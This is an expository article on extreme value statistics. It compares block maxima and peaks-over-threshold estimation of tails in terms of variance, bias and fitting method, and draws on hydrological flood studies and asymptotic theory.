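# Block Maxima and Peaks over Threshold: Efficiency, Bias and the Choice for Small Samples

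## Two ways to estimate a tail from one sample

Extreme value statistics deals with events rarer than any in the available data. Hydrologists use it to estimate flood levels that no gauge has yet recorded, and insurers use it to judge claims larger than any they have paid. Suppose we have n independent observations from one unknown distribution. We want to estimate the probability that the next observation will exceed a level x that is above the largest of them.

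Counting gives no useful estimate of the probability of exceeding a level x that lies beyond the sample. If none of 1,000 observations exceeded x, the observed frequency is zero, and we can conclude only that the true probability is probably below about 3 in 1,000. Fitting a familiar distribution such as the normal to the whole sample gives a positive estimate, but the many ordinary values in the middle determine the fit, and two distributions that agree closely there can differ a thousandfold far out in the tail. The next value can also lie far beyond the record. In an example from *Extreme Values*, a draft textbook by Smith and Weissman, the temperature in Kelowna, British Columbia, reached 44.6 °C on 30 June 2021, more than 5 °C above the second-highest annual maximum in the 1984–2022 series.

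Extreme value statistics therefore fits a distribution to the largest values alone, chosen in one of two established ways. The block maxima method (BM) splits the n observations into k blocks of equal size r, keeps the largest in each, and fits a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to these k maxima. The peaks-over-threshold method (POT) keeps the k observations above a high threshold t and fits a generalized Pareto (GP) distribution to the amounts by which they exceed t, called the excesses. BM is older. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *How long should a block be?*, credit Emil Gumbel with promoting it among engineers in the 1950s and trace POT to work in hydrology from 1970.

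### Block maxima and the GEV distribution

Write F(x) for the probability that one observation is at most x. The maximum of r independent observations is at most x only if all r of them are, so its distribution is F(x)^r. Left alone, this has an uninteresting limit: as r grows, the maximum simply drifts towards the upper end of the distribution, finite or infinite. The theory becomes useful once one subtracts a location b and divides by a scale a, both of which change with r. The extremal types theorem, which Fisher and Tippett first stated and Gnedenko later derived more rigorously, concerns these rescaled maxima. If their distribution settles down to any limit other than a single fixed value, the limit must be a GEV distribution:

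G(x) = exp{ −[1 + γ(x − b)/a]^(−1/γ) }, wherever 1 + γ(x − b)/a > 0.

At γ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − b)/a]}, the Gumbel distribution. The theorem resembles the central limit theorem, with maxima in place of averages. A wide range of distributions F lead to one small family of limit distributions.

The shape parameter γ, called the extreme value index, describes how heavy the tail is. When γ is positive, the probability of exceeding x falls off like x^(−1/γ). Doubling the level divides this probability by four when γ = 0.5 and by sixteen when γ = 0.25. Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has γ = 1/ν. When γ is zero, as it is for the normal distribution, the tail thins out about as fast as an exponential. When γ is negative, the distribution has a finite upper endpoint, which for the GEV is b − a/γ. The uniform distribution has γ = −1.

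Smith and Weissman recalculate an analysis that the meteorologist A. F. Jenkinson did by hand, on 92 annual maximum floods at Hartford, Connecticut, from 1843 to 1934. The largest was 30 feet. The fitted values are b = 19.68, a = 3.48 and γ = −0.258, which put the upper end of the distribution at 33.2 feet. Solving G(x) = 1 − 1/T with these values gives the return level, which a block maximum exceeds once in T blocks on average. With one-year blocks, the return level is 29.1 feet for T = 100 and 30.9 feet for T = 1,000, which is more than ten times the length of the record in years.

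This kind of extrapolation relies on a property that only the GEV has. If single observations follow a GEV distribution, the maximum of m of them follows one too, with the same γ and with a location and scale that one can calculate from m. An analyst who trusts the fit for one-year maxima can therefore compute the distribution of 50-year maxima without having observed one.

### Excesses over a threshold and the GP distribution

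The limit theorem behind POT is easiest to see through the example with which de Haan (1971), in *Weak limits of residual life times*, opened his report: a light bulb that has already burned for t hours. If bulb lifetimes are exponential, the remaining life has the same distribution whatever t is. For other lifetimes the remaining life changes with age, and de Haan asked what it can look like, after rescaling, as t grows without bound. For lifetimes with no upper limit he found only exponential and Pareto forms. Balkema and de Haan (1974), in *Residual Life Time at Great Age*, and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, extended the result and turned it into a statistical method. Given that an observation X exceeds a high threshold t, the probability that it exceeds it by more than y is approximately

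P(X > t + y | X > t) ≈ [1 + γy/σ]^(−1/γ),

which is the tail of the GP distribution with scale σ and shape γ. At γ = 0 it becomes exp(−y/σ).

The two theorems hold under the same condition. Excesses over a rising threshold approach a GP distribution exactly when rescaled block maxima approach a GEV distribution, and γ is the same in both. Pickands notes that the condition holds for all the common continuous distributions.

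The GEV formula can be derived from the GP formula. Suppose the number of observations above t in one block has a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and each excess follows the GP distribution. Then the number of observations above some higher level x is also Poisson, with mean λ[1 + γ(x − t)/σ]^(−1/γ). The block maximum is at most x when that number is zero, which has probability exp{−λ[1 + γ(x − t)/σ]^(−1/γ)}. This is a GEV distribution. If observations exceed the threshold once per block on average (λ = 1), the GEV location is t and the scale is σ.

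### From fitted parameters to a high quantile

A high quantile x_p is the value that a single observation exceeds with a small probability p. In BM, the maximum of a block stays below x_p with probability (1 − p)^r, which is close to exp(−rp). Setting this equal to G(x_p) and solving gives

x_p ≈ b + a[(rp)^(−γ) − 1]/γ.

In POT, an observation exceeds x_p if it first exceeds t, which a fraction k/n of the sample did, and then passes t by more than x_p − t. Multiplying the two probabilities and solving gives

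x_p ≈ t + σ[(np/k)^(−γ) − 1]/γ.

Since r = n/k, rp equals np/k, and the formulas have the same form. They differ only in the data used to estimate the three parameters. Inverting them gives the probability of exceeding a level x beyond the sample, which for POT is (k/n)[1 + γ(x − t)/σ]^(−1/γ).

Most of the difficulty is in estimating γ. With n = 1,000, k = 50, a threshold of 10 and σ = 2, the estimated value that one observation in 10,000 exceeds is 19.3 if γ = −0.1, 22.4 if γ = 0, 27.2 if γ = 0.1 and 34.7 if γ = 0.2. Errors in σ and t matter much less this far into the tail. In *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*, Bücher and Zhou (2018) compare the two methods mainly by how well they estimate γ, because the error in γ typically determines the large-sample behaviour of errors in high quantiles and tail probabilities.

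### Variance, bias and the choice of k

Both theorems describe limits, so the GEV and GP distributions are approximations at any finite r or t, and the analyst has to decide how far into the tail to go. Keeping few values makes the estimates vary widely from sample to sample, while keeping many brings in ordinary values that the limit distribution does not fit, which biases the estimates. For both methods, the variance of the estimated γ falls in proportion to 1/k, and the bias grows as k increases and less extreme data are included.

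Belzile and Davison illustrate the bias with 921 daily maximum gust speeds from a weather station in Southern California, recorded each January and on 1 February from 1996 to 2026. The highest gust was 92 miles per hour. When they fitted the GEV distribution to blocks of a single day, the implied 50-year maximum was far above that. Fits to long enough blocks roughly agreed with one another and implied lower extremes.

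Long blocks also lose precision, and Belzile and Davison calculated how much. If the observations already followed a GEV distribution exactly and every group of 12 were replaced by its maximum, a confidence interval for the scale from the full data would be only about 0.12 times as long as the one from the maxima. For the value that one observation in 20 exceeds, the ratio is between 0.7 and 0.8. The paper acknowledges that these figures leave out bias, but they support its advice to take the shortest blocks that give stable results.

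The second-order parameter ρ, which is zero or negative, describes how fast the bias disappears. Roughly, the bias behaves like (n/k)^ρ. Keeping half as many values halves the bias at ρ = −1, but reduces it only by a factor of about 1.4 at ρ = −0.5. At ρ = 0, the bias fades more slowly than any power of n/k, so in practice it hardly shrinks at all. The exact definition of ρ needs a further condition on F, and the same F can have different values for BM and POT, written ρ_BM and ρ_POT.

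The usual single measure of error is the asymptotic mean squared error (AMSE), the large-sample variance plus the squared bias. Written out for an estimate of γ, it is

AMSE(k) = s²/k + [B·A(n/k)]²,

where s² and B are constants that depend on γ, ρ and the way of fitting, and A is a function that shrinks at the speed ρ describes. An invented case with n = 1,000, s² = 1 and a bias of k/n, so that ρ = −1, shows the shape of the trade-off:

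| k | Variance | Squared bias | AMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0500 | 0.0004 | 0.0504 |
| 40 | 0.0250 | 0.0016 | 0.0266 |
| 79 | 0.0127 | 0.0062 | 0.0189 |
| 160 | 0.0063 | 0.0256 | 0.0319 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 0.0900 | 0.0933 |

The optimal AMSE is the smallest AMSE over all k, here 0.0189. It allows a fair comparison of two methods because each may use the k that suits it. But A and B depend on the unknown F, so Belzile and Davison consider such results of limited practical value. Bücher and Zhou write that analysts often instead plot the estimate against k and take a value from the first flat stretch of the curve, although the estimates are often rather sensitive to exactly where that stretch is.

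### Maximum likelihood and probability-weighted moments

The size of s² and B depends on how one fits the distribution, and two procedures dominate. Maximum likelihood (ML) chooses the parameters under which the kept values have the highest joint probability density. For POT with excesses y₁, …, y_k, this means finding the σ and γ that minimize

k log σ + (1 + 1/γ) Σ log(1 + γyᵢ/σ).

BM has a similar expression with three parameters. A computer does the search numerically; Jenkinson did it on paper for the Hartford floods.

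The method of probability-weighted moments (PWM) computes averages of the kept values, with weights that depend on rank, and chooses the parameters that would produce those averages. For POT, let P be the mean excess, and let Q be the mean after multiplying each excess by i/k, where i is the number of larger observations in the sample. The estimates are then 1 − 1/(P/(2Q) − 1) for γ and P/(P/(2Q) − 1) for σ. In *On the block maxima method in extreme value theory* (2015), Ferreira and de Haan attribute PWM's popularity in hydrology and climate research to its simplicity and good performance in small samples.

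ML and PWM are each reliable over a limited range of γ, which is the same for BM and POT. ML estimates converge on the true γ when it is above −1, and their errors are approximately normal in large samples when it is above −1/2. PWM estimates converge when γ is below 1 and have approximately normal errors when it is below 1/2, so PWM is riskier for very heavy tails.

### Twelve numbers, kept two ways

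Suppose we split an invented sample of n = 12 observations into k = 4 blocks of r = 3. Block maxima then keeps four values, one from each block. If peaks over threshold (POT) also keeps four, its threshold is the fifth-largest observation, 33.

| Block | Observations | BM keeps | POT keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14, 52, 47 | 52 | 52, 47 |
| 2 | 8, 21, 17 | 21 | none |
| 3 | 33, 5, 39 | 39 | 39 |
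| 4 | 11, 64, 26 | 64 | 64 |

Both methods keep 64, 52 and 39. Block maxima drops 47, the third-largest number in the sample, because it is in the same block as 52, and keeps 21 because it is the largest number in block 2.

The four excesses for POT are 31, 19, 14 and 6, so the PWM fit has P = 17.5 and Q = 4.0625, which gives γ = 0.13 and σ = 15.2. The estimated probability that a new observation exceeds 80 is about 2.5%. The PWM fit to the four block maxima gives γ = −0.53, a tail that ends near 83, and a probability of about 0.2% for the same event. The two probabilities differ more than tenfold, although both methods started from the same twelve numbers. Four values are far too few for either estimate to be reliable, and because the sample is invented, there is no true answer to check them against.

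### How far the two selections overlap

In larger samples the share of common values is predictable. Suppose there are k blocks and we mark the k largest observations in the whole sample. Because the observations are independent and come from one distribution, their order is random, so each marked observation falls into any given block with probability 1/k. If the marked observations fell independently, a given block would receive none with probability (1 − 1/k)^k, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as k grows. The marked observations therefore occupy about (1 − 1/e)k blocks on average, or 63% of them.

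If a block contains any of the k largest observations, its maximum is one of them, so about 63% of the block maxima are among the k largest. The other 37% come from blocks with none of the k largest. BM keeps these smaller values and discards an equal number of the k largest, each of which shares a block with a still larger observation.

The calculation is slightly off for short blocks, because a block has only r places, and each marked observation that falls in another block leaves fewer places there for the remaining marked observations. For four blocks of three, the exact probability that a block holds none of the four largest observations is 126/495, about 25%, so the two methods typically share three of their four values. For 100 blocks of 30, the probability is already 36%.

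This count is the main reason POT became the preferred method. Ferreira and de Haan give the intuition that POT picks up all the relevant high observations, while BM misses some and may retain lower ones. Bücher and Zhou report that researchers generally consider POT more efficient, and cite simulation studies that supported this view. *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima* (Neves and Xu, 2025) reports that statisticians came to see BM as wasteful and that it gradually fell out of favour.

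The count is incomplete as an argument about accuracy, though. The smaller maxima belong in the GEV fit. At x = b the GEV formula gives exp(−1), so the distribution places 37% of block maxima below its location, the level that one observation in r exceeds. Leaving them out would mean fitting the wrong distribution. They also carry information, since a maximum of 21 means that all three observations in the block were at or below 21. The count further assumes that both methods keep the same number of values, but an analyst with the full data can lower the threshold to give POT more exceedances than there are blocks, though this increases bias.

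The choice between the methods depends on the variance and bias of their estimates, and a direct comparison of these contradicts the counting argument. Ferreira and de Haan compared the PWM estimators of γ at equal k and found that BM has the lower asymptotic variance at every γ they considered, despite its supposedly inferior selection. Its bias is larger, except at ρ = 0, where the two are equal.

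## Flood-record studies: how many exceedances match one annual maximum

Hydrologists had found a narrower case of Ferreira and de Haan's variance result four decades earlier. In their field the natural block is a year and the block maximum is the year's largest flood, which is often all that survives of an old record. Where the full record exists, an engineer can instead apply POT to the separate floods and lower the threshold to keep more of them. Hydrologists call the floods kept a partial duration series. The practical question was how many floods per year POT needs to match one annual maximum per year.

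Let λ be the mean number of exceedances per block. In this section, k is always the number of blocks, so a record of k years gives k values for BM and about λk for POT.

*A particular comparison of annual maxima and partial duration series methods* (Cunnane, 1973) compares the sampling variance of the T-year flood estimated by the two methods, using ML fits with γ = 0. For T above about 10 years, the k largest floods in k years (λ = 1) gave a larger variance than the k annual maxima. POT had the smaller variance only if it kept at least 1.65k floods. *A comparative simulation study of the annual maxima and the peaks-over-threshold methods* (Caires, 2009) reviews this result and two later studies of the same case, by Yevjevich and Taesombut (1978) and by Tavares and da Silva (1983). The break-even λ is between 1.65 and 2 in the three studies, so BM does better at λ = 1 in all of them.

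### Where 1.65 comes from

The figure follows from two variance formulas. Suppose the analyst knows that γ = 0, so block maxima follow a Gumbel distribution with location b and scale a. The return level for T blocks is b + ay, where y = −log(−log(1 − 1/T)). For large T, y is close to log T. At T = 100, y is 4.600 and log T is 4.605.

An ML fit to k maxima estimates b with variance 1.109a²/k and a with variance 0.608a²/k, and the covariance of the two estimates is 0.257a²/k. The variance of the estimated level is therefore

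BM: a²(1.109 + 0.514y + 0.608y²)/k.

For POT, the excesses over the threshold t are exponential. Like the remaining life of de Haan's light bulb, they have the same mean at every threshold, and this mean equals the Gumbel scale a. Floods pass the threshold λ times per block on average, so the level they pass once in T blocks is t + a log(λT). The analyst has to estimate a and λ. The mean of λk excesses estimates a with variance a²/(λk). The count of exceedances, if it is Poisson, estimates log λ with variance of about 1/(λk). The two errors are independent, so their contributions add up to

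POT: a²[1 + log²(λT)]/(λk).

As T grows, the log²T term dominates both expressions, leaving 0.608a² log²T/k for BM and a² log²T/(λk) for POT. Since 0.608 is 6/π², the two are equal at λ = π²/6, or about 1.645. Far enough into the tail, only the error in the scale matters, and one annual maximum carries as much information about the scale as 1.645 excesses.

At T = 100 the limit is already a good guide:

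| Values kept from k years | Variance of the estimated 100-year level, in units of a²/k |
|---|---|
| k annual maxima | 16.3 |
| k exceedances (λ = 1) | 22.2 |
| 1.65k exceedances | 16.4 |
| 3k exceedances | 11.2 |
| 5k exceedances | 7.9 |

With 50 years of data, the standard error is 0.57a for BM and 0.47a for POT at λ = 3. POT uses three times as many values, and its standard error is about a sixth smaller.

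The argument holds only for large T. At short return periods the constant terms in the formulas matter, and the two methods no longer estimate the same thing. Langbein (1949), in *Annual floods and the partial-duration flood series*, worked out the difference. If floods pass a level at an average rate of ε per year, the probability that a year has none is e^(−ε). When floods pass a level once in two years on average, 61% of years therefore have none, and the annual maximum exceeds that level only about once in 2.5 years. When floods pass a level once in 100 years on average, the annual maximum exceeds it about once in 100.5 years. Langbein judged the gap unimportant beyond about five years.

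### When the shape is unknown

Cunnane's comparison covers a single value of γ, while the later studies also estimated γ. Wang (1991), in *The POT model described by the generalized Pareto distribution*, assumed GP excesses and Poisson arrival times, which make the annual maxima exactly GEV. Wang derived the PWM fit for known and estimated thresholds and examined how raising the threshold affects estimates of high quantiles. According to Ferreira and de Haan, Wang found POT as efficient as BM for these quantiles. Martins and Stedinger (2001) studied the gains from adding historical floods to the record. Ferreira and de Haan report that, with ML fits, the gains were similar for both methods.

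Madsen, Rasmussen and Rosbjerg (1997), in *Comparison of annual maximum series and partial duration series methods*, used the same pair of matching distributions as Wang and measured the uncertainty of the estimated T-year flood at a single site. A companion study by Madsen, Pearson and Rosbjerg (1997) pooled records from a region. Ferreira and de Haan summarise both studies as finding that POT is preferable when γ is positive and BM is more efficient when γ is negative, with more exceedances than blocks. Many hydrological papers, as Caires notes, write the shape parameter with the opposite sign, so a negative value in those papers means a heavy tail.

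Caires's tables show where such a reversal can come from. In one simulation, Caires drew 100,000 samples of annual maxima from a GEV distribution and 100,000 samples of excesses from a GP distribution, with five excesses per year. The records were 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 years long, and γ ranged from −0.3 to 0.1. Comparing records of different lengths gives the result for other values of λ. For example, the 50 excesses from a 10-year record can be compared with 50 annual maxima.

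These are the root-mean-square errors of the PWM estimate of γ from 50 values:

| | γ = −0.3 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 annual maxima | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 50 excesses | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of values, so the squared ratio of the two errors gives the number of exceedances that match one maximum. This is about 3.3 at γ = −0.3 and about 2.0 at γ = 0.1, though both figures are rough because the errors are given to only two decimals. With 2.5 exceedances per year, BM would therefore estimate γ better for a light tail and POT for a heavy one. The same should hold for estimates of levels far into the tail, where the error in γ dominates.

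Most of the change comes from the POT estimate. With P and Q as defined earlier, the PWM estimate of γ equals 2 − P/(P − 2Q), and in a large sample the ratio P/(P − 2Q) approaches 2 − γ, which is 2.3 at γ = −0.3 and 1.9 at γ = 0.1. The typical percentage error in the ratio is nearly the same in both cases, but a 10% error shifts the estimate by 0.23 for the lighter tail and by only 0.19 for the heavier one. The error of the BM estimate grows slightly as γ rises, because averages of heavy-tailed maxima are less stable.

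This explanation applies only to PWM. With ML fits to 100 values, the errors Caires reports at γ = −0.3 are 0.10 for both methods, while at γ = 0.1 they are 0.08 for BM and 0.12 for POT. Under ML, the break-even λ therefore rises with γ instead of falling. The BM error at γ = −0.3 is doubtful, however, because the ML search failed in 1.2% of those samples, and unstable fits close to failure may have inflated the error in others. In any case, a conclusion about POT and BM for one sign of γ does not carry over between PWM and ML.

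When γ is near 0, a further question is whether to estimate it at all. Rosbjerg and colleagues (1992), in *Prediction in Partial Duration Series With Generalized Pareto-Distributed Exceedances*, generated excesses from a GP distribution and estimated the T-year flood as if they were exponential. For moderately heavy tails and small to moderate samples, the exponential model gave a smaller mean squared error than the correct GP model.

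The size of the variances explains this. With three exceedances per year, T = 100 and ML fits, the exponential fit has variance 11.2a²/k if γ = 0, as above, whereas a GP fit, which also estimates γ, has variance 48.4a²/k. If γ is instead 0.1, the exponential fit underestimates the 100-year level by about 1.35σ, however long the record. By the large-sample formulas, it still has the smaller mean squared error until the record reaches about 70 years. The result of comparing POT and BM near γ = 0 can therefore depend on whether the analyst fits two parameters or three.

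### What Caires found

Later authors have cited Caires's report for different conclusions, each of which it partly supports. Caires wrote it at Deltares, a Dutch research institute, for the government agency that oversees the national water defences. Dutch law then required the defences to withstand loads with return periods of 250 to 10,000 years, depending on the area, while the available records of waves, wind, water levels and river flow covered 5 to 120 years. Earlier analyses of such data suggested that the shape parameter γ lies between −0.3 and 0.1.

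In the simulation of independent values, BM was more accurate than POT at equal counts, for example with 50 values each. At two excesses per year the methods were close, with errors in γ of 0.11 to 0.12 for 50 maxima and 0.12 to 0.14 for 100 excesses. POT was clearly more accurate only above two per year, although Caires's summary describes it as more accurate at "two or more". At five per year, which Caires considered realistic for storms, POT had errors of 0.07 to 0.08 with 50 years of data.

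In the same simulation, PWM performed better than ML for records shorter than 50 years. With 20 annual maxima, the ML estimate of the 10,000-year level had a relative root-mean-square error above 1,000% at every γ. The PWM error ranged from 56% to 183%, which is imprecise but still usable.

Caires then simulated a more realistic series of three-hourly wave heights, in which each value depends on earlier ones and the mean and spread change with the month. The dependence came from a model of Atlantic waves, and the monthly means and spreads came from a buoy in the North Sea. BM kept the annual maxima, and POT kept the peaks of separate storms. To choose the threshold, a program lowered it in steps, which raised the number of peaks from 10 to at most 300, and fitted the GP distribution at each step. It then selected the threshold around which the estimate of γ changed least over about 21 neighbouring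 fits. Both methods used PWM.

For γ = 0, Caires repeated the simulation 1,000 times at each record length. The errors in the 10,000-year level, as percentages of the true value, were as follows.

| Years of data | BM: typical error | POT: typical error | BM: bias | POT: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 162 | 55 | +46 | +10 |
| 20 | 76 | 32 | +18 | +2 |
| 50 | 28 | 17 | +6 | −5 |
| 100 | 19 | 13 | +3 | −7 |
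| 200 | 12 | 11 | +1 | −7 |

Here "typical error" is the root-mean-square error, which includes the bias. POT has a large advantage for short records but almost none at 200 years. As the bias columns show, the BM bias fades as the record lengthens, while POT estimates level off at about 7% too low. The threshold selection may also have narrowed the gap. It capped the number of peaks at 300, so a 200-year record could supply at most 1.5 peaks per year, which is below Cunnane's break-even value.

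Caires concluded that POT is always preferable for records shorter than 200 years and recommended it for every variable, but the tables contain an exception at the lightest tail, where γ is about −0.25. With 100 years of data, the error in the 10,000-year level was 2.8% for POT and 1.9% for BM, and POT estimated γ about 0.10 too low on average. The percentages are small because levels close to a finite upper end hardly differ. In this case the 4,000-year level was 3.82 and the 10,000-year level 3.83. At γ = 0.1, the corresponding errors were 21% for POT and 34% for BM. Which method has the smaller error therefore depends on the sign of γ in these dependent series too. Each case had only 100 runs, so small differences between entries are not reliable.

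Later papers disagree about what Caires's report shows. Bücher and Zhou cite it as confirming that POT is more efficient because BM misses large observations that share a block. That fits Caires's recommendation but not the equal-count results, which show that POT did better because it kept more values. Ferreira and de Haan correctly cite the report as agreeing with their theory that BM has the lower error at equal sample sizes. They add that BM also has the lower error with more than 200 years of data, but Caires wrote only that BM errors are low by then and that the two methods are about equally accurate.

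### Data drawn from the fitted model

Ferreira and de Haan describe the earlier comparisons as based on simulated data and fully parametric models. In many of them, the analyst fitted the same distribution that had generated the simulated values. This is true of Cunnane's calculation and Caires's independent draws. In such studies the excesses are exactly GP at every threshold, so keeping more of them reduces the variance without adding bias. The break-even λ therefore reflects only how much each kept value reduces the variance.

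Real floods follow the GP distribution only approximately, and a small bias can outweigh the lower variance of POT. By the variance formulas, with γ = 0, 50 years of data and T = 100, POT at λ = 3 has a variance 0.103a² lower than that of BM. If BM were unbiased, a bias of 0.32a in the POT estimate would cancel this advantage in mean squared error.

Caires replaced the GEV distribution of individual wave heights with gamma and beta distributions, which reach the limit only in the tail. BM then did slightly worse relative to POT than it had with the GEV. With 200 years of data and a γ of about 0.1, for example, the error in the 10,000-year level was 23% for BM and 16% for POT.

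Van den Brink, Können and Opsteegh (2005) made the opposite recommendation in *Uncertainties in extreme surge level estimates from observational records*. They used a climate model to generate 7,540 years of storm surges at Delfzijl, on the northern Dutch coast. They cut the series into 65 records of 116 years, estimated the 10,000-year surge from each by ML, and checked the estimates against the whole series. No record was long enough to determine the right threshold objectively, and the POT estimates depended heavily on the threshold and tended to be too low. The researchers preferred to fit the GEV distribution to the maximum of each storm season, and advised anyone using POT to take at most four exceedances per year.

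The two Dutch studies disagree about which method to use, but both found that POT underestimates the most extreme levels in long records, which is the dangerous error for sea defences. Caires chose the threshold with an automatic rule, and the report suggests that a better rule would improve POT further. The surge study covers one site and one fitting method, so it does not show that BM is generally better. It does show that POT's advantage in variance can disappear when the threshold above which the GP distribution fits is unknown.

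Dutch safety assessments now need water levels with return periods of up to several million years in some places, but reliable measurements go back only 70 to 140 years (de Valk and van den Brink, 2023, *Comparison of tail models and data for extreme value analysis*). Researchers at the Dutch weather service and Deltares have since turned to large sets of weather-model simulations to address this problem.

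Choosing the threshold is also difficult with observed records. In *Extreme weather exposure identification for road networks*, Schlögl and Laaha applied both methods to temperature and rainfall at 25 Austrian weather stations, each with at least 30 years of data. They set the threshold by the common rule of keeping the √n largest of n daily values, which for 30 years means about 105 values, or 3.5 per year, before they removed neighbouring days. POT gave higher levels than BM at short return periods and lower ones at long return periods. The true levels are unknown, so this difference alone does not show which method erred. In extreme cases, though, Schlögl and Laaha traced considerable bias to a badly chosen threshold, and judged that it far outweighed the benefit of the additional data. They could see the problem only when they drew the two fits in one graph, not from the √n rule or the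 usual diagnostic plot.

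## Theorems for equal numbers of kept values

Many of the flood simulations drew their block maxima from the GEV distribution, and until 2015 most of the mathematics of BM also assumed that block maxima follow it exactly. *Estimation of the generalized extreme-value distribution by the method of probability-weighted moments* (Hosking, Wallis and Wood, 1985) found that the PWM fit has low variance and no severe bias. Its large-sample theory, in which the bias vanishes, applies to values that follow a GEV distribution exactly, but the maximum of a finite block follows it only approximately.

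Dombry (2015), in *Existence and consistency of the maximum likelihood estimators*, called this assumption unsatisfactory and proved without it that ML estimates from block maxima converge on the true values. The proof did not show how large the error is for a given number of blocks. Ferreira and de Haan showed this for PWM in the same year, and Dombry and Ferreira (2017), in *Maximum likelihood estimators based on the block maxima method*, showed it for ML. Similar results for POT were much older. Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Extreme Value Index*, gave a simple direct proof for ML and credited Smith (1987) with an earlier one. From 2017, therefore, researchers could compare BM and POT under both ways of fitting, with the bias included.

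### The second-order condition

The new theorems need a measure of how far block maxima are from their limit. Let V(t) be the level that the largest of t observations stays below with probability 1/e, or about 37%, so that F(V(t))^t = 1/e. The GEV location also has probability 1/e below it, so V(r) serves as b for blocks of size r. The extremal types theorem amounts to the following: for some positive scale a(t) and every x > 0,

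[V(tx) − V(t)]/a(t) → (x^γ − 1)/γ as t grows.

The left side is the rise in the level, in units of the scale, when the block becomes x times as long. At γ = 0 the limit is log x.

For exponential observations with mean 1, the increase in the level from doubling the block approaches log 2, or 0.6931, as the block grows. Going from 10 observations to 20 raises the level by 0.6685, and going from 100 to 200 raises it by 0.6906. Making the blocks ten times as long therefore cuts the shortfall to about a tenth, from 0.0247 to 0.0025.

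The second-order condition requires that this error shrink in a regular way. There must be a function A(t), tending to zero, such that

{[V(tx) − V(t)]/a(t) − (x^γ − 1)/γ} / A(t) → H(x),

where H(x) = (1/ρ){(x^(γ+ρ) − 1)/(γ + ρ) − (x^γ − 1)/γ}.

A(t) gives the size of the error at block length t, and H gives its form across different values of x. A must behave like t^ρ, apart from factors that change more slowly than any power of t, and this is the exact definition of ρ for BM. Exponential observations have A(t) = 1/(2t) and ρ = −1. (Their excesses follow a GP distribution exactly, so POT has no bias for them. The next section takes up such cases.)

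The condition for POT has the same form, with V(t) replaced by U(t), the level that a single observation exceeds with probability 1/t. An observation exceeds V(t) with probability 1 − e^(−1/t), which is about 1/(t + ½), so V(t) is nearly U(t + ½). This shift changes the error by an amount of order 1/t. If ρ lies between −1 and 0, A(t) shrinks more slowly than 1/t, so the shift becomes negligible as t grows, and both methods have the same A and the same ρ. At ρ = −1, the shift's effect and A(t) are of the same order, and the two methods can have different A. Ferreira and de Haan, and later Dombry and Ferreira, therefore limited their comparisons to ρ between −1 and 0.

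### An approximately normal estimate with a bias

Suppose that the observations are independent, that the condition holds, and that k and r both grow in such a way that √k·A(r) approaches a finite number. The estimate of γ is then approximately normal, with

mean γ + B·A(n/k) and variance s²/k.

The constant s² depends on γ and how the distribution is fitted, and B also depends on ρ. Bücher and Zhou write all four combinations of method and fit in this form, which holds for γ above −1/2 with ML and below 1/2 with PWM. The averages that PWM uses have a finite variance only when γ is below 1/2. The lower bound for ML comes from tails that end abruptly. The information that one maximum carries about the location is proportional to (1 + γ)²Γ(1 + 2γ), where Γ is the gamma function, and becomes infinite as γ falls to −1/2.

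The requirement on √k·A(r) keeps the bias no larger than a fixed multiple of the standard error. It also implies that r must be large compared with log k, because the smallest of k block maxima is close to the typical maximum of only r/log k observations. With 1,000 blocks of 50 observations, r/log k is about seven, and a GEV distribution may poorly describe the maximum of so few observations.

The bias formula can be checked by hand for exponential data. The PWM fit to block maxima estimates how much the average maximum rises when the block length triples and when it doubles, using only the sorted maxima and no longer blocks. For a GEV distribution the ratio of the first rise to the second is (3^γ − 1)/(2^γ − 1), so the analyst sets the estimated ratio equal to this and solves for γ. The average maximum of m exponential observations with mean 1 is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. This is 2.929 for blocks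 of 10, 3.598 for 20 and 3.995 for 30, so the ratio is 1.066/0.669 = 1.594. The true γ is 0, for which the GEV ratio is log 3/log 2 = 1.585. Solving with 1.594 instead gives γ = 0.028, however many blocks there are. The theorem predicts the same bias, because B is 0.565 at γ = 0 and ρ = −1, A(10) is 0.05, and their product is 0.028.

With 100 such blocks the standard error is 0.075, so the bias is a little over a third of it. With 2,000 blocks of 10 the standard error falls to 0.017 and the bias exceeds it, although the bias would still be zero under the older theory.

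Dombry and Ferreira also proved that in large samples the likelihood almost certainly has a single peak in a neighbourhood of the true parameter values, so a standard numerical search for the ML estimate will find it if it starts close enough. The result does not guarantee this for very short records, such as the 20 annual maxima from which Caires obtained very large ML errors.

### The four variances

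The two POT variances have short formulas:

- ML: s² = (1 + γ)²
- PWM: s² = (1 − γ)(2 − γ)²(1 − γ + 2γ²) / [(1 − 2γ)(3 − 2γ)]

For BM with ML, the variance depends on how sensitive the log density of a maximum is to each of the three parameters. Let z be an exponential variable with mean 1. For a GEV distribution with scale 1, the derivatives of the log density with respect to location, scale and shape are then distributed as

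D_b = z^γ(1 + γ − z),
D_a = (1 − z − D_b)/γ,
D_γ = log z − (1 + γ − z)[(log z)/γ + (1 − z^γ)/γ²].

The constant s² is 1 divided by the mean square of the residual from the best linear prediction of D_γ from D_a and D_b. At γ = 0, where these expressions are evaluated as limits, D_γ has mean square 2.424. D_a and D_b explain 0.326 of this, leaving 2.098, so s² = 0.477. Dombry and Ferreira give an equivalent closed-form expression, an entry of the inverse of a three-by-three matrix that Prescott and Walden derived in 1980.

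BM with PWM requires an integral, which Ferreira and de Haan evaluated numerically:

s² = C² ∫∫ w(u)w(v)[min(u, v) − uv] du dv, with u and v from 0 to 1,

where w(u) = (c₀ + 2c₁u + 3c₂u²) / [u(−log u)^(1+γ)], c₁ = −γ/(2^γ − 1), c₂ = γ/(3^γ − 1) and c₀ = −c₁ − c₂. The factor in front is C = 1/{Γ(1 − γ)[log 3/(1 − 3^(−γ)) − log 2/(1 − 2^(−γ))]}.

These formulas give the following values of s²:

| Method and fit | γ = −0.2 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.2 |
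|---|---|---|---|
| BM, ML | 0.330 | 0.477 | 0.644 |
| POT, ML | 0.640 | 1.000 | 1.440 |
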